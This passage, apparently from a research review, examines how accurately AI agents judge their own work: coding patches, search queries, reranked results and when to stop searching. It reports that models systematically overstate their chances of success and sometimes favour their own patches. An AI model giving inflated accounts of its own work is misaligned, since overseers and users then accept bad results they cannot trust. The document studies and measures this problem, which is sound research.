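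Before the work, the agent saw only the task and the existing code when estimating its chance of success. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes). In a variant of the review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model and actual success rate | Estimate | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
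| | Reviewing the patch | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Reviewing the patch | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | Reviewing the patch | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

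Every average estimate is far above the actual success rate, and the errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Using the actual success rate as the estimate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three rates, better than any score in the table. Those rates weren't available to the agents in advance, but a developer could estimate them from past results.

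Estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models, even though the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

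The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. Gemini gave nearly every task about 99% beforehand, so its estimates could hardly rank the tasks. If each model's result were equally likely to go either way, all three would go this way by chance one time in eight, so their agreement doesn't add much. The safer conclusion is that reading the finished patch did not noticeably help.

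The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Confidence fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below its real success rate. Confidence fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones (46 points, compared with 38). When Claude reviewed the finished patches, its average estimate was 61%. Perhaps the estimates fell during the runs because the work was unfinished, whether or not it was going to succeed.

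These estimates also show that ECE alone can be misleading. GPT-5.2-Codex at the three-quarter mark and Claude at the halfway mark both had an ECE of 0.19, lower than anything in the table, but their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.52, close to guessing. ECE was low only because the average estimates had come near the true success rates as they fell.

Confidence doesn't always fall during a run. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. In this study the agent doing the work gave the estimates, which may explain some of the difference.

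### Looking for bugs, and a cheaper correction

The bug-finding prompt produced lower average estimates and a lower ECE than the ordinary review for every model. One patch, which failed, was supposed to make a new kind of identifier appear in a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the code further, found that a later step would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The bug-finding prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

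When success is rare, lowering the average estimate is an improvement even if the reviewer finds nothing. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues measured how much the prompt lowered the estimates separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.

| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
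| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for all patches, much like the 40 points in the trip example. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for failing patches than for passing ones, as we would expect if they had found real bugs. The prompt may therefore have helped these two models tell failing patches from passing ones, but neither difference is statistically significant, and 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

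If all a developer wants is lower figures, arithmetic is cheaper than a longer review. Recalibration uses past estimates and their outcomes to work out what each estimate has been worth. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve:

new estimate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is the model's original estimate, and a and b are chosen to fit the past outcomes as closely as possible. If a is positive, the order of the estimates doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. Platt scaling brought the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

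The new estimates are less useful than an ECE of 0.01 suggests. The original estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the fitted curve has to be nearly flat, and most of the new estimates probably lie close to 35%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which Platt scaling puts all of a model's predictions into a single band. The ECE is then excellent, even though the estimates give no information about any particular piece of code.

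Combining estimates has a similar trade-off. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, which reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Taking the higher estimate gave both models their highest AUROC in the study, 0.68 and 0.65, but an ECE of about 0.45. The AUROC differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that the most accurate percentages and the best ranking can come from different methods.

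Asking several models is not a reliable check either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about success for 87% of tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Whether the models were favouring their own work

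Each model was reviewing its own patches, so bias towards its own work could explain the high estimates. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, but only GPT rated its own higher.

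Both reviewers preferred GPT's patches, which may well have been better, since GPT succeeded on 35% of the full set of tasks and Gemini on 22%. If the 25 tasks were typical, an unbiased reviewer would have rated GPT's patches 13 points higher, and GPT's higher success rate would explain more than half of its apparent self-preference. The test didn't include Claude.

### Signals other than the stated percentage

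Instead of relying on the model's written estimate, a developer can use the probability of each token or the internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing its output. Another option is to train the model to give better estimates. All of these options need more access to the model than asking it does.

| Source of confidence | Access needed | Past runs with known outcomes | Performance on new kinds of task |
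|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The model's text | None, except to recalibrate | Works anywhere, usually too high |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | None, except to recalibrate | Varies with the model and task |
| Features of the whole run | Token probabilities at every step | A few hundred | Good on similar tasks, poor on some others |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | About 200 to 1,000 | Not tested |
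| Training on outcomes | Weights, and the means to train them | 200 or more recorded runs, or about 2,900 live attempts | Retrained for each environment |

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that with most agents built on commercial models, asking is the only practical option, because providers rarely expose token probabilities or activations. The percentages GPT-5.1 gave Matsnev were poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 depending on the prompt and the test.

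**Token probabilities.** The simplest alternative to asking the agent is to average the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. This measures how predictable the wording was, and an agent can write a wrong flight number in very predictable wording. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with the agent's stated percentage in five open-weight models on three sets of hard research questions. At the end of a run, the stated percentage had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat every token-based measure in all 15 combinations of model and test. This may not hold for weaker models. In the 7-billion-parameter model used for the outcome training described below, token probabilities initially predicted success better than the model's stated percentages did.

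**Features of the whole run.** *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposed Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses changes in token probabilities over the run. It calculates 48 features, such as how uncertain the first and last steps were, how much confidence varied within a step and how many steps there were. A logistic regression then weights these features and combines them into a probability of success. The table compares the model's stated confidence with a version of the method that keeps only the most useful features. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

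| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, run features | AUROC, stated | AUROC, run features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Both measures improved on the first two tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all of the gain was in calibration, so the method mostly learned that the agents usually failed.

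Zhang and colleagues also trained the method on one test and used it on another without retraining. A version trained on SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as a version trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, the version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. A version trained on seven tests at once had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, which consists of practical tasks that require tools. A version trained on GAIA itself had a slightly worse ECE (0.142) but ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647.

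**Internal activations.** *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) trains a probe to predict an agent's success from the model's activations, recorded at the end of each action and averaged over the run. It tests three small open-weight coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the AUROC was about 0.55 for token probabilities, 0.70 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration and 0.76 for the probe. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computing time. The paper doesn't compare the probe with the models' stated confidence or test it on kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

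Their results include another worthless signal with a good ECE. For DeepSeek-Coder on command-line tasks, recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48.

*The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model will rate its answer to a mathematics problem as correct. A probe trained to predict the model's assessment of its own work would share the model's overconfidence. Mammen and colleagues avoid this by training their probe on actual outcomes.

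**Training on outcomes.** Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model to state better percentages. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, played text games set in a household (ALFWorld), gave a confidence c at every step, and received a reward based on whether the whole attempt succeeded:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

This reward is an inverted Brier score. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward falls short of its maximum by (c − p)², so it is highest when the model states exactly p. Training took 120 rounds of four tasks, with six attempts per task, for a total of 2,880 attempts.

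The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this drop came from learning that the agent succeeded in only one attempt in five. The ranking improved less. Over the first three steps of an attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which it would need to do to choose among three plans for one trip.

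In a second set of games, TextWorld, the trained model improved at telling attempts apart in the early steps. This is not evidence of transfer, because Hathidara retrained the model on those games. In a third environment, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded too rarely for the live test to be conclusive.

The restriction to early steps is important because, by the end of a run, its length may reveal whether it succeeded. An agent that is lost tends to keep going. In Matsnev's household games, a score that used only the number of steps had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99. Any method that sees the whole run, including Holistic Trajectory Calibration, can use this signal, which is a legitimate way to detect a failed run but comes too late to prevent the failure.

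### When a ranking is enough

A good ranking is enough to decide which ten of 100 patches a person should review first, but acting on a patch without review or setting an acceptance threshold requires a usable probability.

Many agents' confidence scores rank their work well but are not usable as probabilities. The research agents tested by Li, Yu and colleagues ranked their answers very well at the end of their runs, but their confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. *EET* (2026), a method for stopping coding agents early, relies on a model's confidence in its own patches. Patches with a confidence above 90 passed the tests 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the agent and model, compared with 9% to 14% for patches below 40. *EET* describes these scores as reasonably well calibrated. They are useful for ranking patches, but where patches rated above 90 pass only 64% of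 the time, a developer who took the scores literally would accept far more bad patches than expected.

The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were much worse at ranking than either of these, possibly because a research agent can usually detect when it hasn't found an answer, whereas a wrong patch can look as finished as a right one. SWE-bench Pro is also harder than the benchmark used for *EET*.

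Barkan and colleagues measured how much models lose by misjudging their chances of success. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, while one that accepts only those it can complete earns an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. But a model that gives every contract at least a 60% chance of success will accept them all, even if it correctly ranks which ones are more likely to succeed.

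Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts, which raised its profits even though its AUROC did not improve. Its stated chances of success fell only a little, so it accepted fewer contracts mostly because it became more cautious. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* reports a related analysis in which the least capable model, Llama 3 70B, had the highest expected profit because it was less overconfident than the others.

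Recalibration can turn a good ranking into usable probabilities, but only while the agent and its tasks stay much the same. Zhang and colleagues trained their method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. The ranking was as good as with training directly on that exam (AUROC 0.645), but the probabilities were much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031, as one would expect when the new questions are much harder.

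A new model can also make the correction wrong. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their own scores on a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, predicting 86% for one run that scored 99.5%. A developer who kept subtracting 20 points after upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would have estimated 66% for that run.

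## Judging search queries and search results

A search query is harder to judge than a Blocksworld plan because its quality depends on documents the model has not seen. To find a bed for Thursday night, the San Francisco agent might search for a hostel with "late check-in" or one with "24-hour reception". Both phrases are sensible, but one may find ten suitable hostels and the other none, depending on which hostels use on their websites.

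A query variant is one of several wordings of a search for the same information. An agent with several variants can choose one before searching, search with all of them and compare the results, or go further and write an answer from each set of results. Waiting gives the agent more information but costs more. With 31 variants, the costs are:

| When the agent chooses | Searches | Answers written |
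|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 1 | 1 |
| After searching | 31 | 1 |
| After answering | 31 | 31 |

### Choosing a query before the search

Search engines often need to estimate how well a query will work before anyone has marked which documents are relevant, a task called query performance prediction (QPP). In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can pick the best of a language model's query variants. They used 56 questions from TREC-RAG 2024, a public benchmark for systems that search and then write an answer, with a collection of 138 million passages. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 30 variants at a temperature of 0.6, five with each of six methods, which made 31 queries including the original. In one method, the model writes an imaginary document that answers the question, to supply words that a real answer might contain.

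The simplest predictors look only at the words of the query and how common they are in the collection. Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is:

IDF(word) = log(number of passages / number of passages containing the word)

With base-10 logarithms, a word found in one passage in 100 scores 2, and one found in one passage in 100,000 scores 5. One predictor picks the query variant that contains the rarest word. Given "San Francisco flights Friday" and "flights to SFO landing before noon Friday", it would pick the second if "SFO" were the rarest word in either query. A rare word tends to narrow the search, but misspellings are also rare, so the predictor can pick a variant because it contains one.

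Other predictors run the search first and use the scores the search engine gives its results. If the scores vary widely, the engine has probably separated some good matches from the rest.

Once a predictor had chosen a variant, a language model wrote an answer from the top five passages. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many facts the answer covered from a list that human assessors wrote. The table gives the lenient version of this score, Nugget-All, which counts both minor and essential facts. Keyword search matches the words of the query, while embedding search compares numerical representations of meaning.

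| How the variant is chosen | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.273 | 0.377 |
| Always the same rewriting method (the best one) | 0.371 | 0.401 |
| Variant with the rarest word | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Best predictor that needs no search | 0.398 | 0.421 |
| Best predictor that uses search results | 0.381 | 0.390 |
| Variant with the best-ranked results | 0.395 | 0.392 |
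| Oracle selection by answer quality | 0.511 | 0.533 |

Most of these predictors are statistics about words and search scores, and a few are small neural models. The experiment shows how much an agent could gain by choosing queries well, and it provides a baseline for a self-judging model to beat. It does not measure self-judgement, because GPT-4o never judged its own queries.

With keyword search, picking the variant with the rarest word closed about half of the gap in score between the original question and oracle selection, which always picks the best variant. Most of that gain came from rewriting the question, not from choosing among the variants. The best single rewriting method scored 0.371 on its own, and choosing added 0.027, or 19% of the 0.140 that oracle selection would have added. With embedding search, the best predictor added 0.020 out of a possible 0.132, or 15%.

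Even these small gains are probably overestimated. Arabzadeh and colleagues compared 25 predictors on the same 56 questions, so the best predictor's score will partly reflect luck. The rarest-word rule came first with keyword search, but with embedding search it did slightly worse than always using one rewriting method. The oracle scores are probably also too high, because the highest of 31 scores will sometimes come from lucky wording or grading.

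Some predictors may also have succeeded just by not picking the original question. By contrast, one predictor that gives longer queries lower scores presumably picked the original nearly every time, because it was the shortest. Its choices scored 0.274 with keyword search, almost exactly the same as the original question.

A language model that judges queries by their wording lacks even these statistics. It may be able to roughly estimate which words are rare in general, but it can't determine how often they appear in one company's files or on one hostel site. If the search engine can report word counts, an agent could add them to the judge's prompt with much less work than running every search.

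### Why the best search results may not give the best answer

The usual measure of a ranked list is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. In its simplest form, it adds up

1 / log2(m + 1)

for every position m that holds a relevant document, then divides the total by the highest total possible. A relevant document adds 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.39 in fifth. If a collection has two relevant documents and a search puts them first and fourth, the total is 1.43 out of a possible 1.63, and the nDCG is 0.88.

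With keyword search, always choosing the query variant with the highest true nDCG (a measure of how well the results are ranked) raised the average nDCG from 0.285 to 0.644. The resulting answers scored only 0.395, about the same as with the rarest-word rule, which had an average nDCG of 0.360. Always choosing the variant that led to the best answer gave an answer score of 0.511, with an average nDCG of only 0.414.

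Suppose a search for the San Francisco trip returns five pages about the same morning flight. All five are relevant, so the ranking is excellent, but the agent gets no information about where the traveller can sleep. A search that returns one page about the flight, one about a hostel and three useless ones has a worse ranking but leads to a better plan. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that repetition and coverage partly explain why a better ranking can lead to a worse plan.

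The rewritten queries may also have helped the answers directly. The model that wrote the answer received the query as well as the passages. If it received the rewritten version, it could have used facts that GPT-4o had put into its imaginary document, even if the search had not found them.

A predictor can therefore be good at recognising well-ranked results without helping to produce a good answer. With embedding search, one popular predictor's scores correlated at 0.33 with ranking quality (nDCG) and −0.04 with answer quality. An agent that asks a model to judge search results should ask whether the results together answer the question, because the five pages about the same flight would all count as relevant if judged one by one.

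### Why studies of generated queries disagree

Medical researchers write systematic reviews to summarise all the evidence on a question. They search databases such as PubMed with Boolean queries, which join terms with AND, OR and NOT. A query about rabies vaccines might begin (rabies OR "rabies virus") AND (vaccine OR immunisation). A query's recall is the share of all relevant papers that it finds, and its precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Reviewers need high recall, and specialist librarians can spend weeks on a single query.

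In 2023, Wang, Scells and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write Boolean queries for systematic reviews. In *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results and found much lower recall on one of the two sets of topics. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) returned to the experiment in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*. The table gives the average recall on the set where Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues found lower recall. Only prompts 4 and 5 include an example of a good query.

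| Prompt | 2023, ChatGPT | 2024, GPT-3.5 | 2025, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 6.7% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 11.5% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 13.9% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 33.4% | 15.0% | 41.4% |

Queries written by human experts found 84% of the relevant papers.

The 2024 and 2025 results come from the same version of GPT-3.5, yet recall was about three to five times higher in 2025. Sampling randomness is unlikely to explain the difference. Staudinger and colleagues averaged each prompt's results over ten random seeds on this model, which should cancel out most of the random variation, and recall was higher in 2025 for all five prompts.

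Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to query validation. In 2023, they removed malformed queries and asked ChatGPT for new ones. The 2024 study did not include this step, and 1,771 of its 11,200 generated queries had misplaced brackets. For the 2025 experiment, they automated the check with a program that confirms that every bracket closes and that AND, OR and NOT appear only where they are allowed, then runs the query on PubMed. The query passes if it finds between one and a million papers. Otherwise the model writes another, up to 20 attempts.

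Validation probably explains only part of the gap. For invalid queries alone to lower recall on prompt 1 from 34.2% to 8.4%, about three-quarters of the 2024 queries would have had to find nothing. Misplaced brackets affected 16% of queries across all models, so most of the failed queries would have had to be well-formed but match no papers. But the 2024 queries for prompt 1 had an average precision of 34.5%. If three-quarters of them had found nothing and scored zero, the average could not have exceeded 25%. Validation could explain the whole gap only if Staudinger and colleagues left empty results out of their precision average.

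The output format does not seem to be the missing factor. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 returned its queries in JSON, and some of the instructions were moved into a separate system prompt. Wang and colleagues tried both changes on prompt 4 with two models and found no statistically significant difference.

These studies don't show how much one model's queries vary when the same request is repeated. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but only one fixed seed, and the spread that Staudinger and colleagues report combines differences between seeds with differences between topics. To measure this variation, a developer would have to send the same request many times for each topic and compare the recall of the resulting queries.

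The results differ most for a prompt that starts from a paper already known to be relevant and guides the model step by step from picking useful terms to assembling the query. On the other set of topics, its recall was 51.7% in the 2023 study, 3.5% in the 2024 study and 64.4% in the 2025 study. Wang and colleagues say this is mainly because the 2024 study picked a starting paper at random, while they reported the query from the best one. GPT-3.5 also failed to produce a query in 45% of its attempts with this prompt in the 2024 study. Wang and colleagues picked the best starting paper after seeing the scores, so 64.4% is an upper limit that a working agent would be unlikely to reach.

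An agent can avoid choosing among its queries by joining them all with OR. This raised GPT-3.5's recall to 73.6%, slightly above the experts' 72.4% on the same topics. However, only about two in every 10,000 papers found were relevant, compared with about 340 for the experts' queries. A search agent that reads five results per query would need to rank such a list before using it.

### What a model could notice in its own query

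One topic in the 2025 study was the immune response to rabies vaccines. GPT-4's query covered rabies, vaccination and the immune response, but it also required each paper to be a systematic review or a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies). The prompt had asked for a query to use in writing a systematic review, which needs the original studies. The query found none of the relevant papers. Two smaller models, from Mistral's API and the Zephyr family, made the same mistake and also found none.

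A program that checks brackets would miss this error, but a careful reader could find it without running the search. Having the model judge its query before searching is therefore more promising for catching misunderstandings of the request than for catching wrong guesses about vocabulary. The model may repeat its misunderstanding when it judges the query, as with the journey time in the trip example, so the judge's prompt should state what kind of document the search is meant to find.

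A stronger model may also avoid the error. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote a query that found 82% of the relevant rabies papers, compared with 95% for the experts. With prompt 3, o1's recall averaged 65% across the first set of topics. Newer models were not always better, though. With the same prompt, GPT-4 averaged 31%, lower than the older GPT-3.5's 44%. Wang and colleagues warn that the test topics and the reviews behind them are freely available online, so some models may have seen the answers during training.

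### Asking a model how good its ranking is

Many systems use a language model as a reranker, which reorders search results to put the most relevant first. In *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rerankers can tell how good their own rankings are. They gave 226 questions, each with 100 passages from a keyword search, to open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and scored the top ten passages by nDCG.

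They compared two sources of confidence. In one, the model added a number from 0 to 1 to its ranking. In the other, the model ranked the passages once by greedy decoding and 20 more times at a temperature of 1, and a program measured how closely the greedy ranking agreed with the others. The measure of agreement gives more weight to the top of the list:

agreement = sum of (0.9^(d − 1) × A_d) / sum of 0.9^(d − 1)

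Here A_d is the share of the first d passages that the two rankings have in common, and the sums run from d = 1 to 10. For a shorter example with only three passages, suppose one ranking is A, B, C and the other is A, C, D. They share the first passage, half of the first two and two-thirds of the first three. The weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the agreement is 1.99/2.71, or 0.73.

| Model | Actual quality (nDCG) | Average agreement | Expected calibration error of agreement | Rank correlation with quality |
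|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.493 | 0.642 | 0.179 | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.496 | 0.641 | 0.171 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.158 | 0.373 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.555 | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.394 |

Stated confidence, which the researchers tested on the Qwen models, was much worse. Most stated figures were above 0.8, while actual quality averaged between 0.51 and 0.54. For comparison, giving 0.8 every time would produce a calibration error of 0.26 to 0.29. The larger Qwen models were not noticeably less overconfident than the smallest.

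Agreement was also too high, by about 0.15 on average for every model. This overestimate accounts for nearly all of the calibration error, so the errors were mostly in the same direction. A developer who had graded some past searches could remove the average overestimate by subtracting 0.15, but the estimates for individual searches would still be rough.

The last column shows how well agreement ranked the searches from worst to best. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 would be no better than chance, so values of 0.34 to 0.39 are modest. One reason is that a question may have many relevant passages. If 30 pages confirm that the morning flight exists, the model can put a different ten at the top each time, and agreement will be low even though every ranking is good. If the model instead makes the same mistake on every run, agreement will be perfect even though the ranking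 is bad. Measuring agreement also takes more computation, because the model has to rank 100 passages 21 times instead of once.

Asking a model to judge one passage at a time might take less computation. An existing method, QPP-Gen, has a model label each passage relevant or irrelevant and calculates the nDCG as if the labels were correct. In tests by Guo and colleagues, its calibration error was between 0.20 and 0.39, higher than agreement's for all four models, because the models labelled too many irrelevant passages as relevant. But QPP-Gen was better than agreement at ordering searches by precision (the share of relevant passages in the top ten) for three of the four models.

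Training improved the stated estimates considerably. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B either to state the expected score as a number or to mark each of its top ten passages 1 or 0 for relevance. The single number ranked the searches slightly better (rank correlation 0.60, compared with 0.57), but the list of marks was much better calibrated (error 0.18, compared with 0.28). This is probably because the model only has to make ten simple judgements, and a program does the arithmetic.

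The trained models still overestimated the quality of their rankings. Guo and colleagues trace this to the training labels, most of which came from another language model, Qwen3-32B. On the test questions, Qwen3-32B rated the rankings higher than human assessors did, and the trained models learned to do the same. Training on outcomes can correct a model's self-judgement only if the outcome labels are accurate.

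### Stopping before the evidence is good enough

A search agent also has to decide when it has enough evidence to answer. Answering too early is like approving a bad plan, and searching again when it already has enough is like rejecting a good one.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured both errors with a benchmark called SeekBench. They counted evidence as good if it was clear and contained enough information to answer the question. Human experts labelled 190 runs to establish the method, then GPT-4.1-mini labelled 28,493 runs on seven sets of factual questions. The agents, which all used small models, were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

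| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Failed to answer despite finding good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Training reduced how often the agents answered too early by 28 percentage points and increased how often they gave no answer by less than six, which is a good tradeoff.

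The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without any. Some questions are hard both to research and to answer, so more searching would not necessarily have raised the 8.4% to 31.6%. The 31.6% is surprisingly low. Either the agents often misread evidence that contained the answer, or GPT-4.1-mini rated insufficient evidence as sufficient.

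Shao and colleagues also checked whether the documents supported each step of the agents' reasoning. The agents did best when summarising what they had found, much worse when assessing what they still needed to know, and worst when planning the next search. Even for the agents with worked examples, which were the best group, the documents supported only about 28% of the statements about what was missing. The trained agents scored lower on this, even though they were better at deciding when to answer. They may therefore have decided better more because they generally searched for longer than because they knew what evidence was missing.

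After a poor search, agents found good evidence soonest when they refined the query or followed up on something in the results. Repeating much the same query rarely helped. For example, if a search for "late check-in" finds nothing useful, the agent should try "24-hour reception" or look up a hostel that one of the results mentions.

These findings apply to models with 7 billion parameters and may be too pessimistic about larger ones. The research agents that Li, Yu and colleagues tested for *Last Step Matters* ranked their finished answers well by confidence, which suggests that their confidence tended to be lower when their evidence was weak.

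### Training an agent to notice what is missing

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a search agent only for its final answer, which gives it little information about where a failed search went wrong. Several training methods therefore add a step in which the agent reviews its own evidence. Lee, Song and colleagues tested such a method in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (October 2026). One of their example questions involves the oldest Catholic university in a certain area. An agent trained without any review step treated the University of Pennsylvania as Catholic and stopped searching. A second agent, which had a step for refining what it found, settled on a Catholic university that was not the oldest. The agent trained with self-assessment kept searching until it found the correct one, Villanova.

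During training, the agent searches and gives an answer as usual. The same model then reviews the whole run in a separate prompt. It lists the conditions in the question, notes which of them the evidence has settled, and judges the run complete or incomplete. If it judges the run incomplete, the agent receives the review, searches further, and answers again.

The reward has two parts:

reward = final × 0.8^(n − 1) + 0.5 × change

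Here "final" is the reward for the last answer and n is the number of reviews, so each review after the first reduces the reward for a correct answer by 20%. This discourages the agent from handing in poor work and waiting for the review to fix it. The "change" term compares the answers before and after the review:

| Answer before the review | Answer after the review | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
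| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a run with two reviews receives a reward of 1.3 when it ends with a right answer, −0.05 when a wrong answer stays wrong, and −1 when the review leads the agent to abandon a right answer. Fixing a wrong answer is rewarded no more than keeping a right one, because otherwise the agent could raise its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

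The review takes place only in training. The finished agent searches and answers without a separate judge, and is meant to have learned to notice gaps as it goes. The table compares it with four other search agents that Lee and colleagues retrained using the same questions and model, Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column gives the best score among the four on each test, but its average is that of the best single agent.

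| Test | Best other search agent | Self-assessment training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (usually one search) | 51.5% | 50.8% |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 52.0% | 61.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several documents) | 44.0% | 64.5% |
| GAIA (long research tasks) | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (long research tasks) | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 34.5% | 42.9% |

The benefit was greatest on questions that require facts from several documents, where an agent can easily stop with one condition unchecked. It was much smaller on the three sets of simpler questions, where there are few chances to stop too early. The agent trained with self-assessment beat the best other agent by three to four points on two of these sets and trailed it slightly on the third, Natural Questions. On two of the hardest tests the benefit was close to zero, probably because a model this small can't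 find the evidence even when it detects that something is missing.

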